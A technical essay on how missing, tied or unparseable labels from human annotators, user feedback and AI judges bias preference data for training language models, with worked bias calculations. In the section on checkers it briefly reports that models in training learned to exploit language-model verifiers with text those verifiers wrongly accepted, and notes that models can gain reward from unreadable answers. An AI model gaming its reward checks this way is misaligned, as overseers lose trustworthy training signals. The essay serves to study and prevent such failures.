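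A time limit can have the same effect as a preselected button if the software submits the form as is when time runs out. The software should instead close the item as expired, with no value. Checks for votes that come too fast are more common in published work. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. Together with other filters, this check removed 394 of 1,685 votes, and the project did not convert them to ties.

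Programmers may be tempted to infer a missing answer from the rest of a partly completed form. NVIDIA's annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities before comparing the two. If an annotator stopped after the ratings, the software could record the response with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one. In early experiments for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, however, preferences derived from ratings worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry reward models. Annotators also consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A program that checks only whether the first score is higher would record a preference for the second response whenever the scores are equal.

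### Combining votes when some annotators did not answer

Suppose a project asks three people to compare two responses, A and B. One prefers A and the other two skip. If the software divides the votes for A by the number of people asked, A gets a third of the vote and B wins even though nobody chose it. Dividing by the number of votes cast gives the right winner but makes one person's opinion look unanimous. The record needs to include the number of people asked, the number who answered and each vote.

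For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses. Fewer than 10 per cent of samples had fewer than three usable votes, because annotators had skipped the task or called both responses invalid. NVIDIA averaged the three votes closest to one another and rounded the result to a whole number. It removed the 10 per cent of tasks where those three votes differed by more than two points.

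These rules raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.843. Part of the rise is automatic because the procedure selects votes that agree. The higher figure describes the cleaned dataset and should not be used as evidence of how often annotators agreed before cleaning.

Rounding can also hide a majority preference. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0, although two of the three annotators preferred Response 1. No annotator could vote for a tie, so a 0 in this data means disagreement or weak preference. NVIDIA left out the 22 per cent of samples with a 0. It published such samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* but did not train reward models on them. A developer who downloads that file and counts numbers above zero as wins for Response 2 and all others as wins for Response 1 will label every 0 as a win for Response 1.

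The later dataset also dropped a sample if any annotator chose "Neither response is valid", so the chance of removal grows with the number of annotators. If each person independently picks that option 5 per cent of the time, a sample has a 14 per cent chance of removal with three annotators and a 23 per cent chance with five.

### A model with room for ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended it with a threshold $\alpha$, on the theory that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. With $d$ as the score of response 1 minus the score of response 2, their model gives

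$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(2 \succ 1) = \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set $\alpha$ to $\ln 3$, about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

Take two responses whose true scores differ by 2. With this threshold, the better one wins 71 per cent of comparisons, loses 4 per cent and ties 25 per cent. A developer who then fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gets a different gap depending on what happened to the ties:

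| Treatment of ties | Labels favouring the better response | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 94% | 2.8 |
| Split at random | 83% | 1.6 |
| Annotators forced to choose | 88% | 2.0 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the difference, and splitting them at random shrinks it. Forcing a choice recovers the true gap only under the model's assumption that annotators who would have declared a tie still perceive a faint difference and report its direction. If they click at random instead, the last row matches the one above it.

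Picking a random winner for each tie has the same average effect, over many labels, as giving each response half the weight. But most pairs get only one label, so each random pick trains the model to prefer one of two equal responses.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested how tied pairs affect training. For one translation task, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and the two closest in score as a tie, with the higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as wins made the translations worse. When they replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with one that allows for ties, adding the same pairs did not make the translations worse, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point for similar quality.

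Leaving ties out also had a drawback. A model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone correctly identified 87 per cent of clear pairs in a held-out set but only 33 per cent of tied ones, because it strongly favoured one translation over another of nearly equal quality. With ties in the data and the Rao-Kupper formula in the loss, the figures were 75 and 72 per cent. The ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment tests how the methods handle near-equal pairs but does not show how human ties behave. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties and lists the lack of human preference data with ties as a limitation.

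The evidence from Arena, which has many human ties, is less favourable to tie models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that a corrected model predicted unseen votes better, mostly because it modelled ties, but the leaderboard order barely changed. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions by 1 to 3 per cent across three datasets. Someone who only needs a ranking can probably drop ties without much harm. For training on individual pairs, the translation results are a reason to keep ties and record them under their own code.

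### Whether to offer annotators a way out

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. In an experiment by George Bishop and colleagues (1980), about a third of people gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist when the question offered no easy way to decline. But Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys and found that leaving out a no-opinion option did not make the answers less reliable. People who put little effort into the survey were among the most likely to choose that option, and respondents chose it more often later in the questionnaire, as one would expect if some people use it to save work.

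NVIDIA's data give some support for forcing a choice. The consistent preferences among equally rated responses suggest that many annotators can see a difference when they have to look for one. But some forced answers may be guesses. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8 per cent. The gap was smaller in the two stronger grades combined, at about 23.1 per cent to 21.7. Annotators with no real view may have favoured the response they read last. NVIDIA also suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and the separate helpfulness ratings also lean towards Response 2.

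Neither body of research tests paid annotators comparing AI responses with and without an option not to choose, so whether to offer one remains a judgement. A sensible design would require annotators to pick a response when they can assess both, record how strong the preference is, and provide a separate "cannot judge" button. Using that button should take as much work as answering, so that it doesn't become a shortcut. NVIDIA already asks for a justification of 10 to 50 words with each choice, and an abstention could require the same. Christiano and colleagues instead asked contractors on the Atari tasks to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

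### When users of a product click nothing

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons leave far more responses unrated than paid annotation does. Suppose 1,000 responses receive 10 thumbs up, 20 thumbs down and no click on the rest. The approval rate is 98 per cent if the developer counts unrated responses as approval and 1 per cent if they count as dislike. Excluding them gives 33 per cent, but that figure describes only the people who chose to click.

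Users often leave a response unrated for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant over about 36,000 turns of conversation. An automatic classifier labelled about 75 per cent of turns as neutral, 7 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive, based on the users' messages. The thumbs buttons produced far less data than the classifier did. In interface tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants faced with a potentially harmful response or a technical fault initially passed over the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it, so a serious failure can go without a thumbs-down.

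A model trained on user reactions learns when people tend to react as well as what they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict "love" reactions to Meta's AI assistant from a million conversations, of which 100,000 had such a reaction. The other 900,000 served as negative examples, whether or not users liked the responses. The responses the model scored highest were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so the resulting models favoured long answers over asking for clarification. Its developers did not train directly on these scores and used them only as an extra signal when ranking candidate responses.

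Some projects deliberately infer a label when the user gives no clear verdict. *WildReward* (2026) reclassified about 12,310 ambiguous reactions as positive because the user had reacted positively to a similar request within two turns, which enlarged its positive data by 29 per cent. This inference is documented, but the inferred labels need to be marked in the stored data to distinguish them from praise the user actually gave. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) records the uncertainty instead. A language model reads the user's reaction and gives the assistant a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or returns "null" if the reaction is unclear. A later version asks separately whether the reaction is a clear verdict and what score it implies, so an unclear reaction never has to be recorded as a low score.

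## Turning the output of AI judges and automatic checkers into labels

A human annotator clicks a button, but an AI judge usually writes text, and a program has to find the verdict in it. An automatic checker returns a pass, a fail, an error code or nothing. Whoever writes the program has to decide in advance what it stores when it finds no verdict. Most published measurements of these failures come from using AI judges to evaluate finished models, but a pipeline that uses the same code to label training data will make the same mistakes.

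### How a judge's reply fails

Even a request for a single number sometimes produces something else. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, told seven AI judges to score answers from 1 to 10 and to write nothing but the score. Between 0.9 per cent of replies (GPT-4.1) and 2.6 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) contained no usable score. The failures took four forms, in proportions that varied from judge to judge:

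| Failure | Example | Share of GPT-4.1's failures | Share of Qwen3-14B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal grade | "Score: high" | 42% | 22% |
| Out-of-range number | 0 or 11 | 26% | 19% |
| Interval | "7–8" | 21% | 12% |
| Truncation | The reply reaches its length limit before the score | 11% | 47% |

A higher length limit would therefore help Qwen3-14B much more than GPT-4.1.

Smaller judges and harder tasks produce far more parsing failures. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared pairs of responses on five criteria in seven languages. The parser recovered every verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 62.7 per cent of those from Phi-4-mini. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8 per cent of 52,500 judgements from seven judges were unreadable, but the rate for the smallest judge was 23 per cent.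 Its replies averaged 131 characters, while every other judge averaged at least 738, which suggests that it stopped before giving a verdict rather than reaching a length limit.

Refusals, timeouts and crashes often leave no text to parse, but if the error handler passes on the error, they are easier to detect than malformed replies.

### When the parser finds the wrong verdict

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* used a parser that searched each of the judge's replies for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because the second word contains the first, the parser counted every wrong answer as right and reported 190 correct answers and none incorrect. The researchers noticed because the result implied that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly at the first attempt, and they had read transcripts in which it had not. They changed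 the parser to match whole words and to test for "INCORRECT" first. Since they had kept the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading, which took about 1,000 judge requests per model and a few minutes.

The parser in *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*, from version 2.7.0 of the machine-learning library PyTorch Geometric, has a similar weakness. It searches the judge's whole reply for a 4, then for a 3, a 2, a 1 and a 0, and divides the first digit it finds by 4. A reply of "2" correctly gives 0.5, but "2 out of 4" gives 1.0. If another part of a program passed on an error message containing "429", the HTTP status code for too many requests, that would also score 1.0. The parser works as long as the judge replies with only a digit, but language models don't always follow instructions, according to a comment in the code.

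Patterns that look stricter can fail too. In Python, a search for `([1-9]|10)` with nothing to mark the end of the number matches only the 1 in "Score: 10", so the highest score is recorded as the lowest.

It is safer to accept a reply only if all of it matches the expected format, and to send any other reply to a second step. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, does this for multiple-choice answers. If an answer matches none of its patterns, a fallback AI judge decides whether the text indicates the correct letter. Answers that remain unresolved do not count towards accuracy. Each row also records whether its verdict came from a pattern, a judge or the fallback judge, or whether it has no score, so anyone can recalculate the results without the answers that the fallback judge scored.

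### Constraining the format without forcing a verdict

A developer can prevent many parse failures by restricting what the judge may write. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested how often judges changed their verdicts when asked the same questions repeatedly. In one pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its comparison in free text before giving a verdict. About 24 per cent of its replies could not be parsed because they ran past the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no failures on the same task.

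Such explanations normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the overruns to the model repeating the same text until it reaches the limit, and thinks this judge's deliberately minimal reasoning budget caused the fault. The 24 per cent is therefore not typical of Gemini. Most items still had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, so a minority of items must account for most of the failures, and one item failed all ten times. Such items would often fail again if retried at the same settings.

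For the main study, Ayyagari required a structured reply with two fields, an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. At least 99.8 per cent of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. Why this worked so well is uncertain, since a judge could still repeat itself in the explanation field until it reached the limit. The program also measured the failure rate after each re-run and aborted if it exceeded 1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent after the first.

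If the output format puts the verdict field first, the judge can produce a label before it has reached a verdict. Some software doesn't have the judge write a response. Instead, it compares the probabilities of the two permitted labels as the first token and records the more probable one, even if the judge would have started with a different word. Every request then produces a label, so parse failures never occur.

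*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Three Qwen3 judges would have begun their reply with something other than a label on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs. Across 924 such pairs, the forced reading picked a different winner after the swap on 829 (89.7 per cent), compared with 47.5 per cent when the same judges could write out a reply first. In 827 of the 829 cases, the forced reading had picked whichever response came first, so the label reflected the order of the responses in the prompt.

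Someone who checked only the judges' accuracy would probably miss this bias. The two methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten test conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs with both methods. For training data, however, it matters whether wrong labels are random or all favour the same position. If a pipeline always shows a new model's response second, the forced labels will count against the new model. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the responses are swapped removes most of the forced labels. The evidence comes almost entirely from small Qwen3 models, since the other two judges nearly always began their output with a label.

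Having the judge write a full reply every time requires more generation. Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token and generating a full reply only when that token isn't a label, which avoided 85.5 per cent of the generation in their tests. This shortcut introduces its own errors because, depending on the judge, up to 5.5 per cent of replies that began with one label ended by choosing the other response.

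A judge can write a full explanation of its choice without having a real preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between news summaries of similar length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the choice on 24 to 53 per cent of pairs. The researchers then offered an "Equal" option and had the judges consider each criterion separately, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. This measures consistency, not accuracy, because a judge that always answered "Equal" would never disagree with itself. Even so, it is a good reason to allow ties.

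### What to record when no verdict arrives

Retrying suits a timeout or an overloaded server because the next attempt may well succeed. The retry rule should be the same for every judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the AI judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, retried requests that hit a rate limit. It treated unreadable verdicts from GPT-4.1 as missing, but several days later it re-ran fourteen Claude prompts that had produced unreadable verdicts. Its program for Gemini put parse failures back in the queue whenever a run resumed. A judge that gets extra attempts will have fewer missing verdicts, even if it is no more reliable than the others.

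Raising an error is the safest response when most requests fail. Version 3.3.2 of MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, raises an exception if it cannot read the judge's JSON. But one bad reply can then stop a long job, which tempts programmers to add their own default.

#### Excluding the item

Excluding unreadable scores creates no false labels, but the remaining data may no longer be representative. Xu and colleagues tested whether judges changed their scores after superficial changes to an answer, such as an added note that earlier reviewers had disliked it. They excluded unreadable scores because fewer than 3 per cent of any judge's replies failed, and because the mix of failure types was similar for original and altered answers, to within one percentage point per type.

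The similar mix is weak support, because it could stay the same even if failures rose from 1 to 3 per cent when the answers were altered, so that three times as many altered answers dropped out. The low total is stronger support. Llama-3.1-8B's average score for the original answers was 5.84, so losing 2.6 per cent of the scores could shift that average by at most 0.13 points, even if every lost score was a 1. Exclusion could therefore explain the 0.07-point drop from a negative tone, but not the 1.56-point drop from the note about unfavourable reviews.

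When more verdicts are unreadable, the conclusion can depend on how the researcher treats them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) excluded 30 of 210 responses because the judge's replies were unreadable, including every response to two questions. The judge's error rate was 4.72 per cent on the remaining responses, but would be 18.3 per cent if every unreadable verdict was an error. Publishing both figures, as this study does, lets readers see how much the missing verdicts could matter.

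A range that allows for unreadable replies has to account for every excluded item. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* dropped 55 of its 300 items at an earlier step because of unreadable replies, so the range of 7.6 to 26.6 per cent for one judge's changed verdicts leaves them out. If the three comparisons for each of those items also counted as changes, the upper figure would be about 40 per cent.

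Checking how much the treatment of unreadable ratings changes a judge's error rate takes little work, and the result is often reassuring. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* recalculated each judge's error rate with unreadable ratings counted as positive, counted as negative and left out. The choice changed the rate by less than two percentage points for five of the seven judges and by at most 6.1 points for the other two. Leaving out unreadable ratings still removed some items from the analysis, because the study's statistical model needed at least three readable ratings per item. For one small judge, gemma-3-1b-it, one setting kept only 79 of 150 items from one benchmark and 52 of 100 from another.

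#### Recording a tie or a loss

*LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well AI models handle the Lao language, asks the judge a second time if its first reply is invalid, and records a tie if the second is invalid too, to avoid systematic bias. A tie favours neither response in a single comparison, but it pulls a model's win rate towards 50 per cent, which hurts strong models and helps weak ones. The judge is also instructed to answer "Tie" when two responses are similarly good or similarly bad, so a recorded tie could be either a verdict or a failure.

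Recording failed judge requests as ties can also make a broken judge look competent. In *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators declared so many ties that always answering "tie" would have matched them 47.7 per cent of the time, more often than five of the twelve AI judges did. If a pipeline stored failures as ties, a judge that failed on every request would rank above those five.

Mikhailov and colleagues instead count a missing verdict as the judge's error. This makes sense for someone choosing a judge, because an unreadable reply is useless to them, but the resulting score mixes poor judgement with poor formatting. By this count, Llama-3.1-8B was right 27.8 per cent of the time and Phi-4-mini 25.7 per cent. Among readable verdicts alone, the figures would be roughly 37 and 41 per cent, which puts Phi-4-mini ahead.

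Recording a judge's failure as a loss makes no sense in a preference dataset, because one of the two responses has to take the loss and the failure gives no reason to choose either.

The table below gives a recommended action for each type of failure. "Exclude" means keeping the row, marking it as failed in a status field and leaving it out of training.

| Failure | Recommended action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
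| Verbal grade or interval | Ask for a single number, then exclude | Turning "good" or "7–8" into a score is a guess |
| Out-of-range number | Ask again, then exclude | An 11 could be a slip for 1 as well as for 10 |
| Truncation | Raise the limit or require a structured reply, then repeat | The old limit may cut off the next reply too |
| Refusal | Use another judge or a person, and record the refusal | Dropping refused items leaves gaps on sensitive topics |
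| Timeout or overloaded server | Wait, retry a fixed number of times, then exclude | The failure gives no information about the responses |
| Crash, or failure of many requests | Stop the run with an error | The cause is probably in the set-up |
| Checker fails because of the platform | Repeat the check, then leave the response out of the update | The model did not cause the failure |
| The model's own answer is unreadable | Give a low reward | The model must not gain by avoiding a readable answer |

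### What libraries do by default

Developers who use a library inherit its default handling of judge replies it cannot parse. In flexeval, an evaluation library from SB Intuitions, the code for pairwise judges returns a draw if it cannot extract a verdict or if the extracted number is invalid. It logs a warning and writes the reason, with the judge's full reply, into the result's rationale. Developers who save only the winner cannot find these draws later. PyTorch Geometric returns NaN ("not a number") if it finds no digit in the reply. It asks the judge twice with the answers swapped and averages the two scores, discarding any that failed, so some averages come from a single reply.

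According to the older Hugging Face manual page, the two built-in pairwise judges in TRL that call a chat model limit its reply to one token, so the programmer's prompt has to ask for a one-token answer. A model that begins with "Both responses" reaches the limit before giving a verdict. The judge then returns −1, which leaves the failure visible, whereas forcing the reply into a label would hide it.

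How often such failures occur depends on the combination of model, prompt and task. Villuri and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B began its response with a label on 99.8 per cent of pairs, but they cite another study in which the same model did so only 9.5 per cent of the time with a multiple-choice prompt. A developer therefore has to measure the rate with the prompt the pipeline will use.

If the calling code treats the −1 from a failed request as a win for the second response, the false labels are noise when both responses come from the same model in random order. But if the second response always came from an older reference model, every failed request would train the new model to imitate the old one.

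TRL has changed since that page. A later Hugging Face example imports the judges and the online DPO trainer from a part of the library named "experimental". The example for XPO, another method that trains on fresh comparisons, now uses a reward model instead of a judge. The development version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists 1.10.0 as the latest stable release. Anyone auditing a pipeline should read the code of the installed version, because an online manual may describe a different version.

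For group-relative reinforcement learning, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* allows a reward function to return either a number or None, Python's null value. None is a safer marker for a missing score than −1 because ordinary arithmetic on it raises an error. That protection is lost if later code converts None to NaN and adds up the rewards with PyTorch's `nansum`, which treats NaN as zero. An unscored response then gets the same reward as a wrong one.

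### Platform failures and model failures in reinforcement learning

A false reward of 0, such as one recorded after a checker timeout, can push a model away from a correct answer. Tencent's Hy-Memory has a rule against recording platform failures as model behaviour.

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library for building training environments, treats a failed judge call as a separate kind of error. It sends the row to a failures file and leaves it out of the metrics. The row still carries a reward of 0.0, so code that merges the file back in without checking for the error would count the failed call as a wrong answer. In its documentation, NVIDIA also tells programmers to wrap only the judge call in this error handling. If they wrap the whole scoring function, the software will record ordinary bugs in their own code as judge failures.

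NVIDIA treats a timeout, a failed login or a network fault as a judge error, but treats a reply that arrives and cannot be parsed as a wrong answer. That is fair if the model in training wrote the unreadable text, but if the judge wrote it, the model loses its reward because of the judge's mistake. With a failure rate like the one in Ayyagari's pilot, about a quarter of correct answers would earn nothing. In *LaoBench*, Gao and colleagues count an unreadable answer from the model under test as incorrect, but do not count an unreadable verdict from the judge as a loss.

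Malformed output from the model should still score low. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the software excludes unreadable answers. If the model wrote nonsense on 30 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong, its measured accuracy would rise from 60 to 86 per cent without one more correct answer. Excluding unreadable answers from training can also make them more common, because updates that make wrong answers less likely leave the excluded ones relatively more likely.

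A checker can time out because the model wrote a program that never finishes or because the machine was overloaded, and the error code can be the same in both cases. To tell these apart, a developer can rerun the check on an idle machine, along with a reference solution known to work. If the reference also times out, the problem is the platform or the time limit. If only the model's program times out, the low reward is correct.

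When the platform is at fault, the trainer can leave the response out and calculate the group's mean and standard deviation from the others. In the earlier example, where one of eight correct solutions timed out, the seven remaining rewards are all 1. Every advantage is then zero, as it would have been without the timeout.

#### Checkers that finish and get it wrong

A checker can also run normally and reject a correct answer, for example because the model wrote 0.5 and the reference answer is 1/2. *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) reported such false rejections in more than 38 per cent of the model-written responses it studied from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) found that the problem worsened as the model in training grew stronger. Checkers based on language models were more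 accurate on fixed test sets, but models in training learned to exploit them with text that the checkers wrongly accepted.

Some judges are deliberately strict. The judge in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* accepts differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing but rejects synonyms, which suits a test of exact terms. In training, the same rule would penalise a model for a correct answer that used a synonym.

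Loose matching causes the opposite error. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. A simple checker searched for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, so it would accept "it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the correct answer was Mars. An AI judge that looked for the final answer changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. With the corrected labels, the measured rate of abandoning correct answers rose by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

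## Calculating the bias that a default introduces

Dropping failed comparisons, storing them as ties or letting a default pick the winner may change the share of wins the dataset records. The size of the change depends on how often requests fail, what the software writes when they do, and which response would have won if they had succeeded. A developer can find the first two in the logs and the code, but usually can't know which response would have won, because nobody judged those comparisons.

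### Three kinds of missing judgement

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on. The classification goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, which set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the subject, credits Rubin with three categories, which apply to labelling as follows:

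| Category | What the chance of a non-answer depends on | Labelling example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the pair | An overloaded server drops 8 per cent of requests, whatever they contain |
| Missing at random | Only information the pipeline has recorded | Coding prompts time out more often than chat prompts, but within each group the timeouts have nothing to do with which response would have won |
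| Missing not at random | The judgement itself, even after allowing for everything recorded | An AI judge explains itself at greater length when it prefers the long response, so those replies hit the length limit before the verdict more often |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data explain it. If failure rates in the logs differ between groups of prompts, the judgements are not "missing completely at random". Logs cannot be used to distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because that would require the missing judgements.

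*Clarifying missing at random and related definitions* (Mealli and Rubin, 2015) distinguishes data that are missing at random from a process that always produces such data, which is a stricter condition. A pipeline must meet the stricter condition for its owner to reuse a correction on next month's labels.

### Failures unrelated to the preference

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with a long and a short response, and annotators would prefer the long one in 60 per cent of them if they judged every pair. Requests fail for 8 per cent of the pairs, completely at random. On average, the 800 failures include 480 pairs that the long response would have won and 320 that it would have lost. That leaves 5,520 real wins for long responses and 3,680 for short ones.

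| What the pipeline does with the 800 failures | Wins recorded for long responses | Share | Bradley-Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 5,520 of 9,200 | 60.0% | 0.405 |
| Records ties, worth half a win each | 5,920 of 10,000 | 59.2% | 0.372 |
| Records a win for the first response, with the order randomised | About 5,920 of 10,000 | 59.2% | 0.372 |
| Records a win for the short response | 5,520 of 10,000 | 55.2% | 0.209 |

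The last column comes from solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the score difference. If long responses win a share $s$ of comparisons, their score exceeds that of short responses by

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

This calculation assumes that every pair has the same gap. A real reward model gives each pair a different gap, but the figure measures how strongly the labels as a whole favour length. The default favouring short responses makes 4.8 per cent of the labels wrong and almost halves the gap.

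The same calculation works for any pipeline. Let $f$ be the share of requests that fail and $q$ the share of those failures that the long response would have won. Let $d$ be what the software credits to the long response for each failure: 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The error in the recorded share is

$$\text{recorded share} - \text{true share} = f\,(d - q)$$

If the short response wins by default, the error is 0.08 × (0 − 0.6), or −4.8 percentage points. If failures are recorded as ties, it is 0.08 × (0.5 − 0.6), or −0.8 points. Dropping failures gives the same share as filling each one with the average of the answered pairs, so $d$ is then the long response's share among those pairs. Here that share equals $q$, so the error is zero.

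An error of a few percentage points in the preference rate changes the score gap more when the preference is clear. If annotators preferred the long response 95 per cent of the time, the true gap would be 2.94. The same default at the same failure rate would lower the recorded rate to 87.4 per cent and the gap to 1.94. Even if annotators always preferred the long response, the recorded gap could not exceed 2.44.

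### Errors in both directions and errors in one

Filling the failures with a random winner makes about 400 labels wrong, since a random pick is wrong half the time. Always picking the short response makes a similar number wrong, 480, but shifts the recorded share six times as far, because all the errors favor the short response and none cancel out.

Label noise is symmetric if every true label is equally likely to flip. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) defines noise as asymmetric if labels of one class are more likely to turn into a particular wrong label. A default that always favours the same response is the extreme case of asymmetric noise, because every error goes in one direction. In the example, a true win for the long response has an 8 per cent chance of being recorded as a loss, while a true win for the short response is always recorded correctly.

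Symmetric noise weakens a preference but cannot reverse it unless more than half of the labels flip. A random winner after every failure flips at most half of them, even if every request fails. A one-directional default can reverse a preference at a much lower failure rate. If failures are completely at random and $p$ is the true share, the default records $p(1-f)$, which falls to one half when

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

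For $p$ = 0.6, the limit is 16.7 per cent. Above that failure rate, most labels in the dataset favour the short response. If annotators prefer the long response only 55 per cent of the time, the limit is 9.1 per cent, and for 52 per cent it is 3.8 per cent. Such weak preferences are common. In the data that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes, both responses come from the same model, and most pairs show only a weak preference.

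A developer who knows the rate and direction of the errors can undo their average effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the DPO loss for preferences that flip at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$. The equivalent correction for a recorded share is to subtract $\varepsilon$ and divide by $1-2\varepsilon$. If the default is a random winner, $\varepsilon$ is 4 per cent, and the correction restores the recorded 59.2 per cent to 60 per cent.

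The symmetric correction does not work when all the errors go in one direction. If a developer finds that 4.8 per cent of the labels are wrong and assumes that they flipped at random, the correction raises the recorded 55.2 per cent only to 55.8 per cent. A method with a separate error rate for each label, such as the one in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016), suits this case better. With an error rate of 8 per cent for the under-recorded label and zero for the other, dividing 55.2 by 0.92 gives 60 per cent.

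### Failures that depend on the preference

Now suppose the judge runs out of space more often when it prefers the long response. There are still 800 failures, but the long response would have won 720 of them and the short one 80. That leaves 5,280 real verdicts for long responses and 3,920 for short ones.

| Treatment | Share if failures are unrelated | Share if 720 of 800 would have been long wins | Score gap in the second case |
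|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 60.0% | 57.4% | 0.298 |
| Tie, or random winner | 59.2% | 56.8% | 0.274 |
| Short response wins | 55.2% | 52.8% | 0.112 |

None of the treatments gives 60 per cent. Dropping the failures removes 12 per cent of the long responses' wins and 2 per cent of the short responses' wins. Picking a random winner no longer adds symmetric noise, because it flips 6 per cent of true long wins and 1 per cent of true short wins. The default now reverses the preference at a failure rate of 11.1 per cent, down from 16.7 per cent.

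Dropping the missing judgements gives the exact win rate only if they would have split like the recorded ones, and counting them as ties does so only if they would have split evenly. If the missing judgements would have included 400 wins for each side, counting them as ties would give the correct figure of 60 per cent, while dropping them would give 60.9. LaoBench records a tie after a second invalid reply, which avoids bias only if the failed comparisons would have split evenly.

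Even if nobody knows how the missing judgements would have split, the data still set limits on the true share. In the second case, the long responses' true share is between 52.8 per cent, if they would have lost all 800 failures, and 60.8 per cent, if they would have won them all. The range is always as wide as the failure rate. Here both ends are above 50, so the long responses are certainly preferred, but the size of the preference is uncertain. The earlier check, which recalculates a result with every unreadable verdict counted one way and then the other, produces the same range.

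Bellibatlu and colleagues publish worst-case bounds of this kind for their AI judges and warn that they are wide where refusals are common. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused about a quarter of its relevance requests, a range covering the refusals alone would be about 25 points wide. They also compare judges on the items that all of them answered, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out every item that any judge refused.

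### When random display order protects the data

Many defaults select a response by its position, such as the first response or the last item in a list. If the long response always appears first and failures count as wins for the second, the default favours the short response every time and the long response's share of wins falls to 55.2 per cent. Randomising the order for each pair makes the same default equally likely to favour either response, and the share is then 59.2 per cent. About 400 labels are still wrong, but they no longer all favour the short response.

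This works only if the program fills in the default before translating the position back into a response. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes sample code for an AI judge that puts two responses, A and B, in random order, parses the verdict and swaps the winner back where necessary. The code has no error handler, so a reply that is not valid JSON raises an exception. If a programmer adds a handler that fills in the first position before the swap, each response gets about half of the failures. If the handler is in the calling code and fills in response A, every failure counts for A, whatever the order.

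The function that swaps the winner back can also introduce bias. A simple version might turn "1" into "2" and anything else into "1". It would then record a tie or an empty verdict as a win for response A, but only in the half of the rows where the order was swapped.

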